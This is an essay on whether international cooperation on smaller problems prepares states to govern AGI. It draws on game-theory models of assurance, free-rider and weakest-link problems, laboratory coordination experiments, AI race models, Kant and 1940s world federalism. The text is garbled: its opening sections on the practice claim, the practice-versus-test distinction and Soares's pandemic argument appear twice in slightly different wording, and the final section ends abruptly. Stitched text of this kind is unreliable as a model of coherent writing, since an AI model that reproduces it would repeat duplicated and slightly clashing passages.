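# Does Practice on Smaller Global Problems Prepare the World to Govern Powerful Technologies?

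## The claim that small problems prepare us for large ones

International governance means getting states to act together when no authority stands above them. Governments do this through treaties, informal consultation, and standing bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. People who expect far more powerful technologies, in particular artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities), have asked whether such arrangements could cope with them. One common answer is that they could not today, but that states can get better with practice. On this view, governments that work together on problems within reach acquire organisations, trained people, rules, money and mutual trust. They can later apply this governance capacity to problems they cannot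 solve now. Transfer is the effect that work on one problem has on how well the same or other actors handle a later, different or larger one.

The claim takes several forms. *Even if we can't lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the general case that early work can widen what people are able to do later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sketches a hypothetical path to a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability. The first stage, meant to "build initial capacity", consists of a joint US-Chinese declaration and a pledge against first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that states will not move straight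 to international safeguards and chip tracking, and recommends small steps that extend what they already do. Others make the same case for talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own, as practice for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and for a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

### Practice and test

The advice to start small contains two different claims. One is that smaller problems are practice, meaning that working on them improves later performance. The other is that they are tests, which show how good performance already is. A fire drill can be both, since staff who have walked the route once get out faster next time, and timing the drill shows how long they took.

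In early 2021 Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, was urging colleagues to make governments saner about pandemics because this was "a practice-run for AI". By 2022, when he wrote *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, he saw almost no progress. He now treated pandemics as a test that governments had failed, and concluded that governments that cannot manage the easier problem will not manage AI.

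Suppose, with invented numbers, that you give even odds that the world's governments are capable of serious coordination. Capable governments would solve a given easy problem 90% of the time, and incapable ones 60% of the time. A success then raises your estimate from 50% to only 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. Failure changes the estimate more because even incapable governments usually solve easy problems. The usual replies to the practice claim are that success on easy problems is weak evidence of ability and that failure is strong evidence against it. Both replies treat these problems as tests rather than as practice.

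The argument that failure on an easy problem predicts failure on a harder one assumes that both draw on the same ability. A commenter on Soares's post disagreed, arguing that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another that is objectively easier. If the commenter is right, failure to handle pandemics should change our estimate of how governments will handle AI much less than the fair-coin arithmetic suggests.

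## The claim that small problems prepare us for large ones

International governance means getting states to act together when no authority stands above them. Governments do this through treaties, extensive informal consultation, and standing bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. People who expect far more powerful technologies, in particular artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities), have asked whether these arrangements could cope. One common answer is that they could not today, but states can get better with practice. On this view, governments that work together on manageable problems acquire organisations, trained people, rules, money and mutual trust. Together these make up their governance capacity, which they can later apply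 to problems they cannot solve now. Transfer is the effect that work on one problem has on how well the same or other actors handle a later problem that is different or larger.

The claim takes several forms. *Even if we can't lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the general case that early work can widen what people are able to do later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sketches a hypothetical path to a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability. The path starts with a joint US-Chinese declaration and a pledge against first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, partly to "build initial capacity". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that states will not move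 straight to international safeguards and chip tracking, so it recommends small steps that extend what they already do. Others make the same case for talks on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets on their own), as practice for governing AGI, and for a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

### Practice and test

The advice to start small contains two claims. One is that working on a smaller problem improves later performance, which makes it practice. The other is that it shows how good performance already is, which makes it a test. A fire drill can be both, since staff who have walked the route once get out faster next time, and timing the drill shows how slowly they left.

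In early 2021 Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, was urging people to make governments saner about pandemics because this was "a practice-run for AI". By 2022 he saw almost no progress. His *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) treats this as a failed test and concludes that governments that cannot manage the easier problem will not manage AI.

Solving an easy problem is only weak evidence that the world's governments are capable of serious coordination, because incapable governments would often solve it too, but failing to solve one can be strong evidence that they are incapable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you give even odds that governments are capable. Capable governments would solve a given easy problem nine times in ten, and incapable ones six times in ten. A success then raises your estimate that they are capable from 50% to only 60%, while a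 failure lowers it to 20%.

The pessimistic half of this claim assumes that the easy problem and the hard one require the same ability. A commenter under Soares's post disagreed, arguing that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another that is objectively easier. If so, failure to handle pandemics is much weaker evidence that governments will fail to handle AI.

A failed test does not settle whether the attempt was good practice. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a forum post, points out that campaigners learn what works if they win and at least learn what the obstacles are if they lose. The same defeat can therefore lower one's estimate of present ability and raise one's hopes for the next attempt. A single result is enough to test present ability, but assessing the practice claim requires comparing how states performed afterwards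 with how they would have performed without the practice, which is far harder to determine.

### Five routes from one problem to the next

Practice on small problems can help with later, larger ones only if something from it lasts. The five main candidates are standing organisations, experienced people, beliefs about others' reliability, legal templates and verification tools.

An existing organisation already has staff, a budget and a list of whom to call when a new problem arrives. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, wants AI companies and governments to have venues for coordination before a crisis. The models are the International Health Regulations, which set time limits for states to report outbreaks, and the IAEA's standard scale for nuclear incidents, which helps people avoid disputes over terms during an emergency. Mengesha argues that imperfect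 mechanisms now are better than perfect ones later, because institutions need time "to build institutional muscle". The political scientist Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), made a broader point about regimes, the sets of rules and procedures that govern an issue between states. He wrote that regimes rarely emerge from chaos, because states build new ones on old ones.

People also carry knowledge from one crisis to the next, but only until they retire. Soares considers the idea that advisers who were young and unknown during one pandemic will be senior by the next, and that governments will then listen to them. He has some sympathy for this idea but doubts that good advisers have much real influence.

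Keohane thought that the mutual confidence old regimes create may also make new ones easier to set up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly expects soft law (agreements without legal force) to build trust and institutional memory that states can later draw on to create binding treaties.

Drafters also copy earlier institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the bodies that scholars have used as models for AI institutions, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the physics laboratory CERN. Most analyses that borrow from the IAEA also stress how different nuclear technology is from AI.

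The last route is verification, or checking that other parties keep an agreement. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that rival powers start by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and what their systems can do. These disclosures would prepare the way diplomatically for a later inspection regime. They would also be useful immediately, because each side would learn how close the other is to something dangerous.

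The tools, habits and trust developed on small problems are probably not equally useful for large ones. A radiation detector does not help find a data centre, but a habit of admitting foreign inspectors might. Trust between two governments is weak evidence of how either would deal with a third.

### How practice can do harm

The most obvious drawback of practicing on small problems is the effort it takes. If a campaign needs eight years to win a small ban and the large problem arrives in the seventh, the practice comes too late. Mengesha makes the related point that older regimes learned by doing over decades, and that with AI the possible harm may be too severe and the time too short for that.

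States can also practise the wrong thing. *Global AI Governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) reports that the G20 countries all endorsed fairness as a principle for AI. Applied to facial recognition, the principle led the EU towards bans, while China permits ethnic recognition in the name of social stability. A text that the EU and China can both sign without changing anything is easy to copy but a poor template. The paper also reports that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific body, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had since worked with UNESCO to implement the policy tools it proposed.

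Thin agreements may do harm if governments trust them. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies would file plans for specified emergencies, but concedes that filers might treat filing as sufficient preparation or promise responses they cannot carry out.

Finally, a clumsy early attempt at regulation can strengthen opposition to later ones. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run* describes a hypothetical AI law that is ineffective but alerts the industry and gives one political party an anti-AI reputation, which leads the other party to take the opposite side. Something similar could happen between states. In 2023 the G7 launched its Hiroshima AI Process, and the BRICS group, which includes China and Russia, agreed to form its own AI study group. Governments that practise mainly within such groups may build trust with existing partners but lose the trust of states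 outside the group, where they need it most.

### Three kinds of cooperation problem

How much this matters depends on what makes cooperation difficult. In the tables below, each cell gives your payoff first and the other party's second. To defect means to break or refuse cooperation.

In an assurance problem, each party wants to cooperate provided it expects the others to do so. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Two states that would each rather leave a weapon unbuilt, so long as the other does the same, are in this position:

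| Assurance problem | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| You defect | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A free-rider problem, the many-party relative of the prisoner's dilemma, differs here in one number. Defecting while the other cooperates now pays 5 instead of 2:

| Free-rider problem | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
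| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability you assign to the other side cooperating. In the assurance problem, cooperating brings you 3p on average and defecting brings 1 + p, so you should cooperate once p passes one half. Practice that raises p from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore moves you from defecting to cooperating. In the free-rider problem, cooperating still brings 3p but defecting brings 1 + 4p, which is always larger. The advantage of defecting is 1 + p, so becoming more confident that the other side will cooperate makes defecting slightly more attractive. If the game is played only once, that confidence cannot solve the free-rider problem.

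A weakest-link problem is one whose outcome depends on the party that does least. Smallpox was an example: while any country still had the disease, every other country had to keep vaccinating. Suppose no effort costs nothing, partial effort costs 1 and full effort costs 2, and everyone receives 3 for each unit of effort made by the party that makes least. Your own payoffs are then:

| Weakest-link problem | Other makes none | Other makes partial effort | Other makes full effort |
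|---|---|---|---|
| You make none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You make partial effort | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| You make full effort | −2 | 1 | 4 |

Your best choice is always to match the other party, so beliefs matter here as well, but you need much more confidence in each partner as the number of partners grows. If partial effort is ruled out, full effort pays when the chance that everyone else makes it exceeds one third. With one partner, you need only that one-third confidence. If partners act independently, you need about 90% confidence in each of ten, and about 99.4% in each of 192, the number of other states each UN member faces. If the weakest state is willing but has no clinics or inspectors, confidence doesn't help, and practice has to build that state's capacity.

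Scholars disagree about which kind of problem a powerful technology poses. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms competition both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous to the states in it that it is a trust dilemma, which has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

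Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more conditional answer using a model of two states that each choose to race or pause. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They vary the harm to both sides from losing control of the system, the winner's advantage, the gap between leader and laggard, and the uncertainty over whether anyone can build the system at all. The model produces four situations. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause because racing looks suicidal. In "Preemption", which is most likely when the rivals are level, both race. In "Trust", both prefer a joint pause but each fears that the other will race. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake.

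Confidence that the rival will pause can change the outcome only in the Trust case. Neither side needs it under Safe Harmony, and at least one side would race under Preemption or Subversion even if it were certain the other would pause. A shared assessment of the danger could do more, because the states can move from one situation to another if they come to see losing control as more harmful. Roussel and colleagues think the range of conditions that allow a stable pause is limited but growing.

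### When a free-rider problem repeats

States usually deal with each other repeatedly, which changes the free-rider problem a good deal. Askell and colleagues note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that repetition can make the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma more like those of a stag hunt, because each side can reward and punish the other.

Call the payoff for defecting alone T, for mutual cooperation R and for mutual defection P. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party puts on the next round relative to this one. It reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose each side cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, teach it with the same payoffs as the free-rider table above. The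 two options are worth:

- cooperating throughout: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)
- defecting now: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, the threshold for δ is 2/4, or 0.5. If T rises to 9, the threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75. If δ is purely the chance of another round, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), as the textbook chapter *Repeated Games* explains, so the parties must expect at least two rounds in the first case and four in the second. For two states whose δ is 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 to each, while defecting is worth 6.5 when T is 5 and 10.5 when T is 9. They would therefore keep the smaller agreement but break the larger one, even though their patience and the threat of retaliation are the same in both cases.

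This happens when the temptation to defect grows faster than the value of cooperating. Larger stakes alone do not cause it, since multiplying every payoff by a thousand leaves the threshold unchanged. Success on a smaller problem is therefore reassuring about a larger one only to the extent that the temptation to defect was comparable.

Retaliation also requires someone to notice the cheating. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) treats the ability to tell cooperation from defection as one of the conditions for reciprocity to work. If a cheat receives T for two rounds before the other side finds out, the thresholds rise from 0.5 to about 0.71 and from 0.75 to about 0.87. Verification tools can therefore help with a free-rider problem that trust alone would not solve.

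All of this assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. Suppose that with probability q a single defection ends the contest permanently, and the winner collects T in every later round. The threshold becomes (T − R)/[(1 − q)(T − P)]. It reaches 1 at q = 1/2 when T = 5, and at q = 1/4 when T = 9. Since δ is always below 1, no amount of patience sustains cooperation at or above those values of q. A long record of keeping agreements when either side could punish violations is therefore weak evidence about whether the sides would keep an agreement that one of them could win by breaking. Anyone who thinks that an uncontrolled AI would ruin the winner as well will put a much lower value on that permanent T, so the result again depends on how bad losing control would be.

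Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, rejects modelling each issue as a different game, because states nearly always have to bargain over which agreement to have and then enforce it. A longer expected future makes enforcement easier, as the formula implies. But it also makes states bargain harder, since they will live with the terms for longer, and they may hold out for years. A durable organisation built through earlier practice could therefore make the next agreement harder to reach, even while making it easier to enforce.

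### What would count as evidence

A historical case supports the practice claim if we can say what states practised, what larger problem came next, what carried over and how, and what else could explain the result. Showing only that the smaller problem came first proves little. Keohane warned against assuming that institutions arose because of the functions they came to serve, since they may have arisen for unrelated reasons. One safeguard he suggests is to show that the people who made them expected them to serve those functions. The equivalent evidence for transfer is a traceable link, such as a clause that drafters took from an older treaty or inspectors who moved from one agency to another.

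One of the two most important confounders is that governments solve the easy problems first. Another commenter under Soares's post, quoting the researcher Anders Sandberg from memory, wrote that things are "easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". The commenter's examples were chemical weapons, which are not very effective in modern war, and CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals, which industry could replace. A run of early successes may therefore reflect the order in which problems were solved rather than growing skill. This order can also hide a real benefit of practice, because states that have improved may still fail at the harder problems that remain.

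The other confounder is that good relations may cause both the early and the later success. Two friendly governments that sign a small agreement this year and a large one in five years might have signed the large one without the small one. Roberts and colleagues list perceived threats, trust and the alignment of interests among the factors that determine how far states cooperate, and all of these can change independently of earlier agreements. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, ties the feasibility of cooperation to the constraints that states face, so a change in circumstances can make an agreement possible without anyone having learned anything.

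Experimenters can deal with both confounders by randomly assigning groups to start with small or large stakes, but nobody can do this with states. A historical case is therefore stronger evidence that practice helped if states with similar relations but no practice did worse on the later problem, or if what states built through practice kept working after their relations turned bad.

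## Laboratory groups that start with small stakes

*One Step at a Time* (Asher, Nikolov and Ye, 2015) tested whether groups cooperate better at high stakes if they have first cooperated at low ones. In July 2010, 256 people, most of them students, played a weakest-link game on computers in groups of four at Renmin University of China in Beijing.

In each period every player received 20 points and the computer announced a stake. Players could give exactly the stake or nothing. If all four gave, each got the stake back and as much again. If anyone held back, those who had given lost what they gave. With a stake of 14, a player finished the period with 34 points if everyone gave, 20 after giving nothing, and 6 after giving when someone else did not. Players could not talk. They knew neither the later stakes nor the number of periods, and afterwards they learned only whether all four had given.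 The experimenters assigned groups at random to three paths, which differed for six periods and then met at the same high stake (14 in most sessions, 12 in two of them):

| Path | Stake in periods 1–6 | Stake in periods 7–12 | Groups succeeding in period 7 | Groups succeeding in period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 14 | 14 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Low, then a jump | 2 | 14 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
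| Gradual rise | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 14 | 66.7% | 61.1% |

With eighteen groups on each path, the percentages in the last column amount to three, six and eleven successes. The gradual groups' lead over the groups that faced high stakes throughout is too large to attribute to chance. Their lead over the groups that jumped is less certain (p = 0.06 across the six high-stake periods), and the difference between jumping and starting high could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The experiment therefore supports raising the stakes in steps much more strongly than it supports only starting small. Asher and colleagues registered the experiment in 2015, five years after the first sessions, so we can't tell from the registration which comparisons they had planned.

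It is slightly odd that the size of the stake mattered. A player gains the stake if the other three all give and loses it if they don't, so a player who cares only about average earnings should give whenever the chance that all three will give is above one half, whether the stake is 2 or 14. Players probably trusted each other less to take the risk when the stake was higher. In the first period, more than 90% gave when the stake was 2, and about 60% when it was 14. If players decide independently, all four will give about 66% of the time at the low stake (0.9 to the fourth power) and 13% at the high stake. The actual success rates were over two-thirds at the low stake and about 17% in the main high-stake groups.

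After that, a group that had failed in one period succeeded in the next less than 20% of the time, while a group that had succeeded usually did so again if the stake stayed the same. When the stake jumped from 2 to 14, more than half of the groups that had been succeeding failed. The share of players who gave fell by only about 15 percentage points, but one dropout is enough to make a group fail. When the stake rose gradually, each small increase caused fewer than one in ten successful groups to fail.

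The experimenters explain this with a simple model. Each player assumes that the others have a ceiling, the largest stake they are willing to risk. After a success at 12, everyone knows that all the ceilings are at least 12, so 14 is a small increase, whereas a success at 2 tells players almost nothing about whether the others would risk 14. Each period is a test in the sense of the previous section, and it becomes practice because all four players see the others pass it. In a 2013 follow-up with 24 players, those who expected the others to give were much more likely to give, and their expectations rose after a success. This fits the model, though players may have stated beliefs to match what they had already decided to do.

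### New partners

After the twelfth period, the experimenters shuffled everyone into new groups of four, which then played eight periods at the high stake. This directly measured how well cooperation transferred from one set of partners to another. In the first period with new partners, 86.1% of the players from gradual groups gave, compared with 73.9% of the other players. The difference disappeared by the second period, and the gradual players earned no more from their extra willingness to give than the others did, and if anything slightly less.

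The confidence of people from gradual groups did not last because too few of their new partners gave. About 77% of all players gave in that first period, so a given player's three new partners would all have given only about 46% of the time, just below the one half that makes giving worthwhile. The people from gradual groups had rightly learned to trust their old partners, but they then extended that trust to strangers who had mostly had worse experiences. If all four members of a new group had come from gradual groups, each could have expected the other three to all give about 64% of the time, and the confidence might have lasted. If states behave at all similarly, trust that a few governments build among themselves will not last long in a wider agreement unless the other governments also arrive with some trust.

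### More partners

A player needs more confidence in each partner as the group gets larger. With the Beijing payoffs and n players who decide independently, each of the others must cooperate with a probability of at least 0.5 to the power 1/(n − 1), which is 0.50 in a group of two, 0.79 in a group of four and 0.94 in a group of twelve.

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used a weakest-link game to which the same arithmetic applies. Players choose a level of effort from 1 to 7. Each extra level costs a player 10 cents and earns 20 cents if everyone else chooses at least that level. Each player earns 90 cents if all choose 7 and 30 cents if all choose 1, but a player who chooses 7 loses 30 cents if anyone else chooses 1. The table shows the confidence a player needs and what happened to groups that started at full size. The row for four players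 comes from the Beijing groups that faced high stakes throughout, and the row for twelve comes from Weber's control groups. The other rows come from earlier experiments that Weber collected, which used variants of the effort game.

| Group size | Confidence needed in each other member | Groups that reached the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 86% of 37 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 18% of 27 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 17% of 18 |
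| 6 | 0.87 | none of 10 |
| 8 | 0.91 | none of 5 |
| 12 | 0.94 | none of 5 |
| 14–16 | 0.95 | none of 7 |

If people initially expect a stranger to cooperate about 60% of the time, roughly the rate among the Beijing players at the high stake, then pairs should manage to cooperate and groups of three should mostly fail, which is about what happened.

To get around the problem, Weber started with two players and added the others, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule everyone knew in advance. In nine sessions, the newcomers sat in the room and saw the group's lowest effort in every period before they joined. In three sessions, they waited next door and joined without knowing any of these results.

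All five control groups of twelve fell to the lowest effort level. The three groups whose newcomers did not know the group's history also fell to it by the time they had eight members. The nine groups whose newcomers knew the history did far better overall, but their results varied. In their first period with twelve members, their lowest efforts were 7, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. Three had stayed at the highest level, 7, as they grew, which no group that started large had ever done. Three others had fallen to the lowest level, 1, though they were still above it when they had nine members.

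Nine groups is a small sample, and when Weber counted each group as a single observation, the advantage of the groups with history was only weakly significant (p of about 0.1 against the controls and 0.07 against the groups without history, on one-sided tests). Weber also added the no-history sessions later, at the suggestion of referees, and players in those sessions could tell who was joining, so the newcomers' knowledge was not quite the only difference. Still, the newcomers who succeeded had not practised. They had only seen a list of past results, and they knew that everyone else knew they had seen it. For states, this would favour public records of who kept which agreement. A new government that does not know or believe the record would be in the same position as the newcomers who had not seen the past results.

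One of the groups that collapsed shows how practice can go wrong. Its lowest effort had fallen by one as new members joined, and the players began to treat this as a rule. In later periods, several of them lowered their effort in advance because they expected the next arrival to lower the minimum anyway.

Twelve is also a small number. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2023) used a game modelled on a bank run, in which savers do best if they all leave their money in, but each may fear that the others will withdraw. When the better choice was risky enough, large groups always settled on the worse one, which could not be predicted from the behaviour of groups of ten. Theory had not predicted the difference either. A pilot agreement among ten countries may therefore be a poor guide to the same agreement among 190.

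### From an easier game to a harder one

In all of these experiments, the later problem was a bigger version of the earlier one. Devetag (2001), in *Precedent Transfer in Coordination Games*, instead gave groups of seven an easier game first. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned the reward for it only if at least that many people chose the same number. Three people could earn the reward for choosing 3 whatever the other four did, but the top reward required all seven to choose 7. After fourteen periods, the same group played a weakest-link game.

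Seven of the twelve groups reached the best outcome in the easier game, and six of those seven then reached it in the weakest-link game. Of the five groups that fell short in the easier game, one reached the best outcome in the weakest-link game. Among eleven groups that played the weakest-link game first, none reached the best outcome and ten ended at the worst.

Devetag assigned players to the two orders at random. If the order made no difference, all seven successes would fall among the twelve groups that had the easier game first only about three times in a thousand. The groups that did well twice may still have contained more trusting people, in which case the easier game partly tested for trust. Some of the gain could also come from an hour's experience of playing such games, regardless of how they went, although four of the five groups that had failed at the easier game failed again.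 Success also took time to re-establish. Only one group had all seven players choosing the top number in the first period of the new game.

Cason, Savikhin and Sheremeta (2011), in *Behavioral Spillovers in Coordination Games*, found the same kind of carry-over from a game in which payoffs depend on the group's median effort to one in which they depend on the minimum. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the experimenters changed the groups' members between games. In another version of the paper, Cason, Samek and Sheremeta report that success did not carry over when people played the two games at the same time. That is a little discouraging for diplomacy, because governments work on many problems at once.

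Whether failure also carries over is less clear. Cason and colleagues saw no sign that groups that had done badly in the minimum game did worse in the median game. Devetag's results were mixed. In the basic version of an easier game, four of five groups that had failed at the weakest-link game reached the best outcome, compared with three of six groups with no earlier game. In a version that paid more as more people chose the same number, only one of six groups that had failed reached it, compared with four of six with no earlier game. With so few groups, these differences might be noise. Still, the results suggest that failing at one problem need not prevent a group from succeeding at an easier one.

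### When the larger problem rewards free-riding

The most important step for powerful technologies may be the move from an assurance problem to a free-rider problem. Two experiments on this step had nearly opposite results.

In *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency* (Camerer and Knez, 2000), students played five periods of a weakest-link game and then five of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. Nearly all the pairs learned to cooperate fully in the first game. In the opening period of the dilemma, 71% chose the most cooperative action, compared with 15% to 30% among pairs who had played only the dilemma. Camerer and Knez note that few of the many changes researchers have tried in this game have had so large an effect.

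However, both games had offered choices numbered 1 to 7. When the experimenters cut the dilemma to three choices, numbered 1 to 3, half of the players chose the most cooperative one, compared with 29% and 42% in the two rounds of the control condition. The difference was no longer significant, even though the choice that was best for both players was still available under a different number. Players seem to have carried over mainly the idea that "we both play 7", and much less a general habit of trusting each other.

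Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, kept the labels the same and changed a single payoff. Two players who cooperated earned 20 cents each, two who defected earned 10, and a player who cooperated alone earned nothing. The experimenters varied the temptation, meaning what a player earned by defecting alone. Below 20 cents the game is an assurance problem, and above 20 it is a free-rider problem. Groups of ten students played about thirty rounds of one game, then about thirty of the other, and then went back to the first. The figures show how often players cooperated:

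| Temptation in the three stages | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 30, then 10 | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| 30, then 10, then 30 | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| 15, then 25, then 15 | 68% | 5% | 67% |
| 25, then 15, then 25 | 10% | 63% | 12% |

Players who had cooperated almost without exception for thirty rounds stopped within a few rounds once defecting paid more, and full cooperation did not survive the change in any group. These players did no better in the free-rider game than people who had played only that game. Mutual cooperation was possible in principle even there, because each round had a five-in-six chance of being followed by another. Groups that had defected for thirty rounds mostly cooperated as soon as the temptation to defect fell.

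The way the experiments paired people could explain the gap. Camerer and Knez's players kept the same partner throughout, whereas Duffy and Fehr changed the pairs every round, so nobody could reward or punish a particular person. States are more like the fixed pairs. Duffy and Fehr also mention an experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand in which people who had grown used to cooperating in a repeated dilemma were more generous in later one-off games. So habits can outlast the incentives that formed them, at least for a while. But I don't think negotiators should rely on that when the temptation is large, because in Duffy and Fehr's groups raising the temptation from 15 cents to 25 was enough to overcome the habit.

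Slow growth seems to help somewhat even when players earn more by free-riding. In *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014) split groups of six students in Zurich into the two who contributed most to a common pot in the first period and the four who contributed least. In a full group of six, a player got back only a third of a point for each point contributed, so keeping it always earned more. After ten periods apart, the pairs were contributing far more than the groups of four. The four then joined the pair, either all at once or one at a time.

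Once all six people were in the group, average contributions over the next six periods were 9.7 points out of 20 after slow entry and 5.7 after fast entry. Over the last ten periods, the averages fell to 6.7 and 3.4. Slow entry delayed the decline but did not stop it. Much of the difference among the original pairs appeared before any newcomers arrived. Pairs who had just heard that four people would join at once cut their contributions to about 10 points, while pairs expecting newcomers to join slowly stayed above 15.

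Raising the stakes in steps has a similarly limited effect in a free-rider problem. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma twice and varied how much of a fixed total was at stake in each round. Pairs did best overall when more was at stake in the second round, but cooperation in that round was still low.

### From students to states

Because random assignment rules out the two confounders discussed earlier, these experiments show that practice at low stakes can cause cooperation at high stakes, but sometimes fails to. They don't show how often either would happen among governments. Camerer and Knez say the validity of their own work outside the laboratory is "always a matter of debate".

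Some features of the laboratory make cooperation harder than it is in diplomacy. The Beijing experimenters banned talking and hid how many people had contributed, partly to make the task difficult. Governments can negotiate, inspect and ask each other for explanations, so they may have less need for small steps to learn what the others will do. But Weber notes that large groups struggle to coordinate even when they can communicate.

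Other features make the laboratory task easier. The average player in Beijing earned about three dollars, and a group that failed could try again a minute later. Everyone knew the payoffs, which were the same for all, and no player could be voted out partway through. Most importantly, a stake of 14 posed the same problem as a stake of 2, only seven times larger. A larger problem between states may also raise the temptation to cheat, which undid cooperation in Duffy and Fehr's groups.

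Finally, the experimenters in Beijing decided when the stakes would rise, and no group could choose to stay at 2. States set their own pace, and laboratory players who did the same were not very good at it. In a related experiment, Weber put one player in charge of each group's growth. All four managers added people too quickly and saw effort fall, although two of them started again more slowly and built groups of twelve with lowest efforts of 6 and 7. When Ranehill and colleagues let members vote on how many people to admit, the groups kept contributions high but stopped growing too early, and earned about as little as the groups that had taken everyone in at once. Recently admitted members opposed further entry most strongly.

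## Proposals for a world government

Players in the laboratory could always refuse to cooperate. A world government would be a single political authority over all states, with power to make and enforce law, so it could penalize refusal. If an enforcer fined every defector more than 2 points in the free-rider table above, each player would score higher by cooperating, whatever the other did, and neither would need patience or trust. But states would have to create the enforcer while they can still refuse. Advocates of a world government, or something close to it, disagree about how much power it needs and whether limited cooperation leads up to it.

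### A federation that cannot compel

In his 1795 essay *On Perpetual Peace*, the philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a federation of states that would protect each member's freedom and try to end all wars, but could not coerce its members. Kant argued that neighbouring states threaten each other even when they are not fighting, so they have to establish peace. He wanted states to abolish standing armies over time and to stop borrowing money for foreign quarrels. He also wanted them to become republics, because citizens who must fight and pay for a war think harder about starting one than a ruler who loses nothing by it.

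Kant thought that states should, rationally, submit to enforceable law, as individuals have done, and form a growing state of nations. Because states refuse, he argued, they have to settle for an expanding alliance as the "negative surrogate" for a world republic, and war may still break out. He feared war less than he feared one power absorbing the rest. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

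Kant thought a federation would begin when one powerful and enlightened people formed a republic, and that other states would gradually join it. He relied on self-interest to drive much of this growth, since trading states have reasons to prevent wars whatever their morals. His theory describes how limited cooperation could grow, but it does not clearly claim that states get better at cooperating through practice. If states join because they have become republics and begun to trade, those changes could explain both the early alliances and the later ones.

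### Law that binds individuals

The world federalists of the 1940s thought that an alliance of this kind left the cause of war in place. In *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), Emery Reves traced war to unregulated contact between sovereign groups and claimed that wars occur wherever such groups meet. This claim is too strong, since Finland and Sweden are sovereign neighbours and neither expects the other to attack. But the book sold widely after the bombing of Hiroshima. By April 1947 it had sold hundreds of thousands of copies in the United States and appeared in seventeen other countries, according to *Interview with Emery Reves* in the magazine *Federation*. A hostile reviewer in *The Spectator* (1947) attributed its success to fear and guilt, for which Reves had supplied the nation-state as a scapegoat.

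Albert Einstein endorsed the book. In a magazine article of November 1945, he proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain found a world government and give it all their military strength. The only other power it would need was the right to intervene where a minority was oppressing a majority. Einstein admitted that he feared the tyranny of such a government, but he feared another war more. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put forward in 1946, covered only atomic energy.

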